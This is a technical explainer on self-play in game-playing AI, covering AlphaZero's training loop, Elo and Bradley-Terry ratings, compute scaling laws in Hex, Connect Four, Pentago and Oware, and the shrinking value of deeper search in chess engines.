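# Diminishing returns in self-play, and whether the curve has an asymptote

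## How self-play works and how playing strength is measured

In self-play, a computer program learns by playing against itself or its earlier versions, or by solving problems it has generated. The method developed in board games, where the rules alone decide who has won. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he began at IBM in the 1950s, tuned its evaluation of positions partly by playing against a copy of itself. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program from the early 1990s, reached master level through self-play.

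The modern form of self-play comes from DeepMind, an AI company in London. Its program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first trained on human experts' moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The gains from self-play usually shrink as training continues. Whether playing strength approaches a limit depends on how the training works and on the scale used to measure strength.

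### One round of AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop between a neural network and a search. The network takes a board position s and returns a list p, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a number v, which estimates how the game will end for the player to move. The value of v ranges from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. In symbols, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Training starts with random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

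Before each move the program runs a Monte-Carlo tree search, which in training consists of 800 simulations. A simulation walks from the current position down a tree of possible continuations. AlphaZero took the rule for choosing the path from AlphaGo Zero, and Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), spell it out: at every step, take the move a with the largest Q(a) + U(a). Q(a) is the average of the values found so far below that move. U(a) is a bonus for exploration,

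U(a) = k · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)),

where P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) the number of earlier simulations that went through it, and k a constant. The bonus is large for a move that the network rates as probable and the search has hardly tried, and it fades as visits pile up. When the walk arrives at a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the resulting value enters the averages of all the moves along the path. At the end, the share of visits that each move received becomes the search's own probability for it, π.

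In an invented example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The first simulations go mostly to A, but they keep reaching positions with poor values a few moves later, so A's average drops and later simulations shift to B. After 800 simulations, A has 160 visits, B 600 and C 40, so π is 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05.

The program then picks a move at random with the probabilities in π, plays it, and searches again for the other side, continuing until the game ends. Each search adds random noise to its starting probabilities so that unusual moves are tried too. At the end, the program scores the final position by the rules of the game and stores every position with its π and the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, from the viewpoint of the player to move in that position.

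Training draws positions from that store and adjusts θ so as to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the moves a. The first term is the squared difference between the actual result z and the predicted result v. On average it is smallest when v equals the mean result of games that pass through the position, which is why v comes to estimate an expected outcome. The second term compares the network's probabilities p with the search's probabilities π, and for a given π it is smallest when p equals π. The third is a small penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, with c as its weight, and guards against overfitting.

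In the example, the second term starts at 1.24 (with natural logarithms) and would drop to 0.69 if the network reproduced the search's probabilities exactly. If the network had predicted v = 0.3 and the player to move won, the first term would be (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49.

The adjusted network then plays the next games. In AlphaGo Zero, it first had to win more than 55% of the points in a 400-game test against the best network so far. AlphaZero has no such test and always plays with its latest parameters. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names this as the only difference between the two systems' self-play procedures. The preprint's chess run produced 44 million games in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. Each type of game needs its own run because, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go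 well.

### Why the search can teach the network

Self-play improves the network because the network and search together play far better than the network alone, which produces training examples stronger than the network's own moves. A network trained only to copy its own moves would not improve. Each search uses hundreds of evaluations of later positions, and training teaches the network to approximate the result in a single step.

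The AlphaGo Zero results show how large the difference can be. Silver and colleagues entered the fully trained network in a tournament without search, letting it play whichever move it gave the highest probability. It reached 3,055 on the Elo scale, which the next part defines. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was slightly higher at 3,144. With search, the same AlphaGo Zero network reached 5,185.

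Silver and colleagues write that the search usually selects much stronger moves than the network alone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, sees the main advantage as sparing the learner from having to work out afterwards which of its many moves won the game. His claim that the search proposes "a strictly better action every single move" is somewhat too strong. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) says the search improves on the network as long as the value estimates that guide it are accurate enough. Early in training they are not, but the other target, z, can correct them because it is the result of a finished game, which is determined by the rules.

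The network can therefore learn from the moves in a given round only to the extent that the search's probabilities differ from its own. Where p and π are equal, the second term of the loss produces no further change in the network, even if both favour the same wrong move.

### Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strength

How closely a program's moves match those of experts is a poor measure of its strength. The AlphaGo Zero team trained a second network of the same design on human games. That network correctly predicted professionals' moves in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network, but the self-play program was beating it within its first day of training. Researchers therefore measure strength by results against opponents.

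The usual scale is the Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a positive number γ, its strength, and sets

E_A = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

The two formulas express the same model in different units. Substituting R = 400 log₁₀ γ + c, where c is any constant, turns the second into the first. A 400-point gap means the stronger player's γ is ten times the weaker player's, so their expected scores are in a ratio of 10 to 1.

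If two players are 100 points apart, the ratio of their strengths is 10^(100/400) = 1.78, and the stronger player's expected score is 1.78/2.78, or 64%. Inverting the formula gives the rating gap for a given score: R_A − R_B = 400 log₁₀(E_A/(1 − E_A)). A score of 51% corresponds to a gap of 400 log₁₀(0.51/0.49), or about 7 points. The gap is the same whether that score comes from 51 wins and 49 losses or from 2 wins and 98 draws.

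DeepMind's papers print the Elo formula with base e instead of base 10, apparently by mistake. The AlphaGo Zero paper equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning. For that gap, the formula gives 76% with base 10 and 62% with base e.

AlphaGo Zero's rating was 327 points higher than that of AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had learned partly from human games. The rating formula converts that gap into an expected score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 games in a separate 100-game match with much longer thinking times. In chess, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The other 839 games were draws, so AlphaZero scored 57%, which corresponds to a rating gap of only about 52 points.

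The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player in a pool would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so the zero of the scale is a convention. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, a study of small AlphaZero programs, set their weakest program at 100. DeepMind tied AlphaZero's ratings to published values for the programs it played. A rating of 5,185 in Go therefore cannot be compared with a rating in chess. A rating also applies only to a program running on a particular machine with a particular thinking time, which was five seconds a move for the 5,185 rating.

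Ratings calculated only from games between successive versions of one program can be too high, because a version may have learned to beat similar versions more often than it would beat other opponents. The AlphaGo Zero team therefore included the matches against the human players Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation, writing that the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

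Very large gaps are also unreliable because a clean sweep doesn't show how large the gap is. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0, and the formula gives an infinite gap for that score. A true gap of 800 points would produce the same score more than a third of the time. The tournament ratings put the two programs 1,446 points apart, but that figure must depend on results against players of intermediate strength and on the assumption that a single number can describe each player's strength. That assumption fails when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a case discussed in a later section.

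### Perfect play and the ceiling

Consider a game in which two players move in turn, both see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the rules bring every game to an end. Chess qualifies in the form that AlphaZero plays, where the third occurrence of a position, or fifty moves without progress, makes the game a draw. (A "position" has to include whatever history such rules refer to.)

Every game of this kind has a definite result with best play, and one finds it by working backward. The rules assign each finished position a value of win, draw or loss. If every legal move from a position ends the game, the value of that position is the best result available to the player to move. Repeating this step gives values to earlier positions, back to the opening position.

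In a simple example game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who faces no stones has already lost. A player who faces one or two stones takes them and wins. Three is a losing position, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. Four and five are winning positions, because the player can leave the opponent with three. Six is a losing position again, because either move leaves four or five.

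Perfect play means never worsening this value. Chess engines can play the simplest endings perfectly by using tables that cover every position with up to six, and sometimes seven, pieces. These tables are computed backward in this same way, but chess as a whole has far too many positions for that. Silver and colleagues cite a common belief that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, but this has not been proved.

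A ceiling exists whether or not anyone can carry out the calculation. Suppose two players play two games, swapping sides after the first, and the opening position is worth x to the player who moves first. A perfect player gets at least x when it moves first and at least −x when it moves second, so it gets at least zero in total. No opponent, however strong, can therefore average more than 50% against it. The rating gap between perfect and random play is also finite, though it may be enormous. A player that moves at random has a minute chance of getting through a whole game without a mistake, so its expected score is greater than zero.

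This ceiling concerns results against perfect opponents. Two perfect players can score differently against opponents who make mistakes. From a drawn position, one may play for a simple draw while the other chooses complications where the opponent is likely to go wrong. A perfect player's rating therefore depends on the pool of opponents, as other ratings do.

AlphaZero's v also differs from the value that backward reasoning assigns, because it estimates the average result under the program's current play, including mistakes. It changes as that play improves. Neumann and Gros compared the two values in Connect Four, which computers can solve, and found that larger networks' estimates were closer to the true values.

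### Three shapes of curve

Suppose someone trains the same kind of program with more and more compute (the total amount of calculation) and records its rating each time. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways the rating might change. Each column starts from a rating of 0.

| Training compute | Constant gain per doubling | Shrinking gain, no limit | Approach to a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
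| 1× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2× | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4× | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| 8× | 300 | 183 | 175 |
| 16× | 400 | 208 | 188 |
| 32× | 500 | 228 | 194 |
| 1,024× | 1,000 | 293 | 199.8 |

In the constant column, every doubling of compute adds 100 points. Returns still diminish, because the first 100 points require one extra unit of compute and the fifth 100 require sixteen. A constant gain per doubling corresponds to a power law in Bradley-Terry strength, γ. If γ grows in proportion to C^α, where C is compute and α is a fixed exponent, each doubling adds 400 · α · log₁₀ 2, or about 120α, points. Neumann and Gros report this relation for AlphaZero programs in Connect Four and Pentago. The next section covers the measurements.

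In the "no limit" column, the first doubling adds 100 points, the second 100/2, and the third 100/3. The total takes 83 doublings to pass 500, but it eventually passes any number. In the last column, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the rating follows 200 · (1 − 1/C) and never reaches 200. Only this third curve has an asymptote, a value that it approaches as compute grows without limit.

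The two slowing curves agree up to 4× and are only 34 points apart at 32×, a gap that gives the stronger of two players an expected score of about 55%. With the usual noise in the ratings, a handful of doublings will often not be enough to distinguish the curves.

A finite game puts perfect play at a finite rating, so neither of the first two shapes can hold forever in chess or Go, though they can describe the range that has been measured. An asymptote is a property of a fitted curve, and it may lie well below the rating of perfect play if the network is too small or the training settings are poor. The same is true of a plateau, a stretch of a training run in which strength stops rising. Neumann and Gros found a related case in the board game Oware, where strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Another set of programs they trained with different settings reached higher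 ratings, so perfect play was not the cause.

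## How strength grows with training compute

### The training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random play. The shorter run used a network of 20 residual blocks, which are small groups of layers that add their input back to their output. The longer run used 40 blocks and produced about six times as many games. Each evaluation by the deeper network takes roughly twice as much compute, so the longer run used around twelve times as much compute for self-play. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero once for each of three games.

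| Run | Length | Games of self-play | Updates to the network | When it passed an older program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 3 days | 4.9 million | 700,000 | AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 40 days | 29 million | 3.1 million | finished above AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 700,000 | Stockfish after 4 hours (300,000 updates) |
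| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 700,000 | Elmo in under 2 hours (110,000 updates) |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 700,000 | AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours (165,000 updates) |

The AlphaZero runs look short because 5,000 processors generated their games. Elmo was the reigning computer shogi champion.

All five curves rise steeply at first and then level off. Matches played after training give a rough measure of how much the later updates added. In chess, AlphaZero drew level with Stockfish after 43% of its updates. After training, it won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 rating points. The first 43% of the run therefore took AlphaZero from random play to the level of a champion engine, and the other 57% added about 100 points. In shogi, the final score against Elmo was 91%, or a lead of about 400 points, which AlphaZero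 gained over the last 84% of its updates. These figures probably overstate the gains from later training, because the curves are based on games at one second a move while the matches allowed a minute, and AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did.

A program's rating also depends on its opponents. Each new version of AlphaGo Zero played other versions from the same run at 0.4 seconds a move, and it played older programs whose ratings DeepMind had already published. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a post on DeepMind's website, Silver and Hassabis (2017) chart the 40-day run against horizontal lines for AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. AlphaZero's curves are based on a narrower range of opponents. Its versions played one another and one outside program, which was Stockfish, Elmo or AlphaGo Lee, depending on the game. Once AlphaZero was much stronger than that program, its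 rating depended mainly on games against itself.

DeepMind plotted strength against hours or updates on a linear axis, which makes steady progress look like a plateau. A program that gains 100 points with each doubling of compute takes from day 20 to day 40 of a 40-day run to gain its last 100, so the final weeks look almost flat. The same numbers form a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic axis.

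The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's parameters, also changed during training. For AlphaZero, the team cut it tenfold three times. In AlphaGo Zero's published schedule, it drops tenfold after 400,000 updates and again after 600,000. If the 40-day run followed that schedule, about four-fifths of its updates came at the lowest rate. Network size stayed fixed within each run. A single curve mixes the effects of compute, network size and learning rate. Separating them requires training many networks of different sizes for different lengths of time, which is feasible in a small game.

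### Hex, where programs reached perfect play

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, ran this experiment on Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. The first to connect their own two opposite sides wins, and there are no draws. Jones chose Hex because board size sets its difficulty and its rules are simple enough to run tens of thousands of games in parallel on one graphics card. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so the upper limit on strength is known for those sizes.

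Jones used AlphaZero to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots over the course of the runs. On each board size, each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games, swapping colours for half of them to cancel out the advantage of moving first. To anchor the rating scale, Jones matched the best snapshots against MoHex, found that they scored about even, and set perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

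Each run traced a rough S-shape, from random play through a climb to a plateau of its own. Jones then took, for every amount of compute, the best rating that any snapshot had reached with it. He calls this upper edge the compute frontier. It stays flat at the level of random play, rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and goes flat again at perfect play. The formula he fitted to the rising part is

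rating = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · b − 4,400,

where C is the training compute in arithmetic operations and b is the width of the board.

On the 9×9 board, the formula reaches zero, the rating of perfect play, when log₁₀ C = 8,270/510 = 16.2, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. A tenth of that compute gives a rating of −510. On the 3×3 board, 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations are enough for perfect play. Adding one cell to the board's width multiplies the compute needed by 10^(430/510), or about seven. These amounts are modest by current standards. The fastest program learned to play 9×9 Hex perfectly in a little under three hours on a single graphics card.

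As the board grows, the slope stays the same and the line moves to the right. The gap between random and perfect play also grows. Jones writes that it grows by 500 points per step in board size, but his fitted parameters give 270. The smaller figure must be right, because he reports a gap of about 2,000 points on the 9×9 board, and six steps of 500 from the 3×3 board would add 3,000.

The frontiers from small boards predicted those on larger boards well, and the error shrank exponentially as he added more board sizes to the fit. He looked for sudden jumps, which might have meant a program had found a key insight, and saw none. He acknowledges that this smoothness may be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

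It is less clear whether gains taper off shortly before perfect play or continue at the full rate until they stop. Jones tried a smooth S-curve and a straight line with sharp corners, and they fitted equally well. He kept the corners because their parameters are easier to interpret. If the corner is sharp, someone who watched only the rising part would have had no warning that the gains were about to end. Jones knew where they ended because he had MoHex for comparison.

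He also checked whether the pattern came from the rating method, since Elo ratings can mislead when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a second evaluation, each snapshot played about 64,000 games against a single top-rated program. The results were noisier, but the frontier had the same form. Its slope was 600 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 510, and each step in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by nearly ten instead of seven.

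All these ratings come from programs that searched 64 positions before each move. Jones then gave the 9×9 snapshots searches of between 1 and 512 positions. More search raised the rating, again along an S-curve. For a fixed rating, ten times the training compute replaced about fifteen times the search compute, until no search was left. A program that needed 450 positions per move would need about 30 after ten times the training. This surprised Jones, who had expected search to require much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve it across all positions. Whether it is better to add training or search depends on how often the program will play, since training is done once and search is repeated for every move.

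### From a straight line to a power law

The straight frontier in Hex is the constant-gain curve described earlier, in which Bradley-Terry strength grows as C^α and the rating rises by about 120α points per doubling of compute, or 400α per tenfold increase. With γ = k · C^α, where k is a constant, the expected score of program A against program B is

E_A = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B) = 1 / (1 + (C_B/C_A)^α).

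The constant k has dropped out, and so has the absolute amount of compute. Only the ratio of the two budgets remains.

If α = 0.55 and A has eight times B's compute, then 8^0.55 = 3.14, and A scores 3.14/4.14, or 76%. Each doubling adds 66.2 rating points, so three doublings add 199. The result would be the same whether B had trained for an hour or a year. A third program would need 64 times B's compute to have the same advantage over A.

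The case α = 1 has a simple interpretation, which Jones credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. If A draws two numbers and B draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so A wins two times in three. With n_A and n_B draws, A wins with probability n_A/(n_A + n_B), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with strength equal to the number of draws. The slope is 400 points per tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, uses this slope as a reference line. A steeper curve means the extra compute helps more than the same number of independent attempts would, and a shallower curve means it helps less.

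In Hex, a program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time. Jones wondered if the game might come down to picking the best from a pool of strategies whose size grows with compute, which would give the same win rate. He considered the match a coincidence pending tests on other games. Neumann and Gros (2022) tested other games in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They also point out that the match is inexact, because a slope of 510 Elo per tenfold increase in compute corresponds to α = 1.28 and a score of 71%.

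### Connect Four, Pentago and Oware

Neumann and Gros trained small AlphaZero programs, with hidden layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide, on Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, players place a token, then rotate one quarter of the board, and try to line up five. A Connect Four position has at most 7 legal moves, while a Pentago position can have 288. Neumann and Gros repeated each training run six times with different random starts and left almost all settings at the defaults of OpenSpiel, a public software package.

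To isolate network size, they trained every program for 10,000 steps, long enough that more training made little difference. Strength then grew as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the network's size added about 105 points. This relationship failed only near perfect play. In Connect Four, it failed when programs came within 10 points of a solver that never makes a mistake. Pentago's benchmark, which was not quite perfect, combined the best trained program, given ten times the usual search, with a four-terabyte table of optimal moves for the first half of the game. Ratings flattened as programs approached the benchmark's strength.

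Neumann and Gros counted only the operations spent on self-play and traced the same kind of compute frontier as Jones. It was again straight until it reached the plateau of perfect play. In the table, the exponent for Hex comes from Jones's fit, and the last three columns are calculated from the compute exponents with the formulas above.

| Game | Exponent for network size | Exponent for compute | Points per doubling of compute | Score against half the compute | Compute needed to score 75% |
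|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | not fitted | 1.28 | 154 | 71% | 2.4 times the opponent's |
| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | 66 | 59% | 7.4 times |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | 66 | 59% | 7.4 times |
| Oware | 0.75 | 0.37 | 45 | 56% | 19 times |

Connect Four and Pentago are quite different games, yet their exponents are nearly equal, which led Neumann and Gros to suggest that games might fall into classes that share the same exponents. Two games are weak evidence for that. Neumann and Gros cannot explain why Hex is so much steeper. The cause may be the game itself, or it may be that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while they only widened theirs. Oware, a sowing game from West Africa, fits neither pattern. Its figures are the least reliable of the four because the programs had not finished improving and the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. Neumann and Gros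 returned to the large networks' weaker play in 2024, and a later section examines it.

The exponents also depend on how long the programs train. In a shorter study from the same year, *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Neumann and Gros used a similar set-up but mostly stopped training after 2,000 steps, which they considered enough for the largest networks. The exponents for network size were 0.35 in Connect Four, 0.45 in Oware and 0.65 in Pentago, well below the 0.88, 0.75 and 0.87 in the later, longer study. Large networks need more games to benefit from their size, so part of their advantage doesn't appear in a short run. In the longer study, the exponents rose during training and levelled off for Connect Four and Pentago, but the Oware exponent was still rising when training ended.

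The Elo formula itself might also make a curved trend look straight. The shorter study therefore rated the programs again with PolyRank, which estimates from the games how rating gaps translate into scores, whereas Elo assumes this relation in advance. The trend stayed close to straight, with a slight flattening for larger networks that was clearest in Connect Four. In the longer study, Neumann and Gros built a range of opponents by adding different amounts of randomness to the perfect Connect Four solver, then calculated ratings without using any game between two trained programs. The exponent for network size was almost unchanged, so familiarity among related programs does not explain the power law, at least in Connect Four.

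Playing strength grew much more regularly than accuracy did. On Connect Four positions produced by random moves, the networks' error in predicting the correct result fell slightly with size, then rose again. Their move choices came somewhat closer to the solver's but remained far off, even in networks that scored almost evenly against a perfect player when using search. Random positions are unlike those in real games, which may explain part of the difference.

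The two exponents together give the best network size for a fixed budget. The same compute can pay for many games with a small network or fewer games with a large one. Fully trained strength grows as N^0.88, and the best strength that a budget C can buy grows as C^0.55. If the best network for each budget stops at the same fraction of its fully trained strength, the two must rise together, so that N^0.88 is proportional to C^0.55 and

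N_best ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) = C^0.625.

With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4.2 times as large and trains on about 2.4 times as many positions. The network sizes that Neumann and Gros found on the frontier follow this rule closely in both games.

Efficient training therefore stops early. Programs kept improving well after they left the frontier, but by then a larger network would have been stronger for the same compute. A long flat tail may mean only that the network is too small for the compute used to train it. Neumann and Gros suspect this of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, whose training curves have such tails. If the rule from Connect Four and Pentago held for Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs in the same time by using networks up to a hundred times larger. Neumann and Gros caution that this is a big "if", because those games are much larger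 and DeepMind's networks had a different architecture. Under the rule fitted to Oware, DeepMind's networks were also too small, but by much less. There was also a practical reason to keep them small, since a program with a smaller network can search more positions in the time allowed for a move.

### Chess and full-size Go

Sweeps over both network size and compute seem to exist only for small games. The general shape plausibly holds more widely, since it appears in four games with different rules, and in Hex it held while the compute needed for perfect play rose about 100,000-fold. The specific numbers are less likely to generalize, because the compute exponent varies more than threefold between the games in the table.

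Even within Hex, extrapolations can quickly become unreliable. Jones does not extend the fitted line to a 19×19 board, but doing so gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for perfect play. The parameters from his second evaluation give 3 × 10²⁶. The two fits come from the same snapshots and differ by a factor of three at 9×9, but by more than 70 at 19×19. Neither number is an estimate for Go, which has different rules and, as far as anyone knows, a different slope.

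DeepMind's figures allow a rough check. AlphaZero's Go run played 21 million games with 800 simulations per move, and the three-day AlphaGo Zero run played 4.9 million with 1,600. AlphaZero therefore did about 2.1 times as much self-play search, with a network that took about the same time per simulation. It won their match 60 games to 40, a gap of 70 Elo points, or 64 per doubling. That is close to Connect Four's 66, but the agreement should carry almost no weight because, with only 100 games, the true gap could be anywhere from 0 to about 150 points. The programs also differed in other ways. For example, only AlphaGo Zero trained on rotated and mirrored copies of its positions.

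*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites the work on Hex, Connect Four and Pentago and argues that performance "may be unbounded" in deterministic games whose best strategy is unknown, depending on the game and on draws. For chess and Go, this can be true only over some range, because perfect play has a finite rating even if nobody knows the strategy. The paper also makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend, which is that chess engines may keep improving over many more orders of magnitude of compute, although they can already beat any human.

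The straight line also appears outside self-play. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits the same formula to agents that learn alone in an environment. Rewards do not track progress evenly in that setting, so the researchers simulated two-player contests between trained agents and calculated Elo ratings from the results, with the random agent at zero. Ratings may therefore rise with the logarithm of compute because of how neural networks tend to learn, whatever the source of their experience.

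*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an AlphaZero-style chess program whose progress stalled. The program, which uses a network with 6.3 million parameters, trained from random play for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. On a ladder of Stockfish 13 opponents with fixed search budgets, it reached 3,251 points with 100,000 searches per move and 1,658 with no search. The developers then tried a larger network derived from the first, which regained the original's strength but did not surpass it in the training time available. They expect only modest gains from training longer with the same method and propose larger networks, deeper search during self-play and a broader store of past games. The network still had much to learn when it plateaued, since search could improve on its unaided play by almost 1,600 points.

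## What deeper search adds in chess, and how draws hide the gain

A program can also get stronger without more training by searching further before each move, as the stalled chess program did. Chess programmers have been measuring the returns to search since the early 1980s, usually by matching a program against a copy of itself that searches one ply deeper. Both copies score positions by the same rules, so the result shows what the extra ply is worth. Computer-chess researchers call this self-play too, although the program learns nothing from the games.

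### One extra ply

Ken Thompson ran the first of these experiments with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that Belle gained an average of 246 rating points per ply in a first series, at depths of 3 to 8 plies, and 217 in a second, at depths of 4 to 9. Strength seemed to rise almost linearly with depth. Four other programs later gained between 195 and 232 points per ply over similar depths.

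Most researchers had expected the gains to taper off, but the matches were too short to show whether they did. Thompson's had only 20 games each. A score of 15 out of 20 gives an estimated rating lead of 191 points, with a 95% range from about 40 to nearly 480. Heinz concluded that none of the earlier experiments had measured the gains reliably, and that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

He then ran 17,150 self-play games with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. In 2,500 of them, two identical copies played each other to check the openings, and White scored 51.4%. The rest made up seven matches. The last column of the table is calculated from his counts.

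| Depths | Games | Deeper copy won | Drew | Lost | Rating gap | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 4.2 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 5.6 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 4.4 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 4.0 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 4.1 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 3.8 |
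| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 3.0 |

The value of an extra ply halved between the second match and the last. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that the gains in the last four matches were smaller than those in the first two, but not how quickly they shrank. Haworth (2003) recalculated the confidence levels and found them higher than Heinz had. Heinz's formula overestimates the sampling error because it treats every game as a win or a loss, and draws make scores less variable. For the match between 12-ply and 11-ply searches, his formula gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, while counting draws as half points gives 1.0.

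Fritz's gains per doubling of compute fell as it searched deeper. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* includes the objection that one ply is a smaller relative advantage at depth 11 than at depth 5, so the fair comparison for 6 v 5 is 12 v 10. Measured that way, Fritz shows no diminishing returns, because its last two steps add up to 185 points, more than the 159 for the first. But each ply multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor, so going from 10 plies to 12 multiplies it twice, while going from 5 to 6 multiplies it only once.

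Later experiments went deeper. Ferreira used Houdini 1.5a at depths of 6 to 20 plies, and the chess programmer Ed Schröder took Stockfish 9 to a depth of 31 plies. In Schröder's results, on rebel13.nl's *Experiments* page, the ninth ply was worth 254 points, the fifteenth 70 and the twenty-first 29. His last match, 31 plies against 30, ended level but had only 100 games. The Stockfish project's figures, on its wiki page *Useful data*, fall from 191 points for the eighth ply to 126 for the eleventh and 52 for the eighteenth.

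Search depths are hard to compare between engines. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, a search that examined every move could reach perhaps 8 to 10 plies in practice. Modern engines get much further by discarding most moves early and following a few important lines beyond the nominal depth. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers on average about 1.5 moves per ply. ProDeo, Schröder's older and much weaker engine, searches less selectively. It scored 92% against Stockfish 8 when both searched four plies, but 44% when both searched ten.

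### How often an extra ply changes the move

An extra ply can affect the game only if it leads the program to choose a different move. Suppose a capture loses a piece three plies later. A very shallow search chooses the capture, a slightly deeper one rejects it, and even deeper searches seldom return to it. The first few plies therefore reveal short tactics like this one, and the twelfth can add only what takes twelve plies to unfold. In many positions, one move is so clearly best that nothing found at that depth would change the choice.

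The decline appeared only in later experiments. In 1997, Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn ran the program Crafty on 347 positions. According to Heinz, each extra ply from the ninth to the fourteenth still changed its choice in about 15–17% of positions. Heinz found a steady rate of around 15% in his own program, DarkThought, at depths of up to 16 plies. In later runs with Crafty, which covered thousands of positions and reached 18 to 20 plies, the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and faster in positions near the end of the game.

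Fritz's gains, however, had already halved at depths where Crafty and DarkThought were still changing their choice of move at a steady rate. The changes probably mattered less. Heinz's games lasted about 66 moves, so if Fritz changed its choice as often as Crafty did, the deeper copy would have played about ten moves per game that the shallower copy would not have chosen. Yet at 12 plies against 11 it won only 36% of the games, so most of the new moves must have led to the same result as the old ones.

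### Gains per doubling of thinking time

Thinking time is a better measure than depth because it means the same thing for every engine. Schröder gave one copy of Stockfish 9 twice as much time as the other and repeated the match with longer and longer time limits. The doubling added 109 points at 15 seconds for 40 moves, 83 at one minute, 66 at two minutes, and 46 at five minutes. It added 52 at ten minutes and 45 at twenty, but those matches had 100 games each, too few to show whether the gain levels off. The 52, for example, could be anything from about 10 to 95.

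Stockfish has since become far stronger, and extra time still helps it. *Useful data* includes a test in which each version plays with and without a 20% time advantage. From Stockfish 5 to Stockfish 17.1, the advantage was worth between 28 and 39 points, with no clear trend. In a separate test at five seconds per game plus a small increment per move, the value of the same advantage fell from 33–38 points for Stockfish 7, depending on the openings, to about 25 for Stockfish 15. Between those versions, the engine gained some 550 to 660 points.

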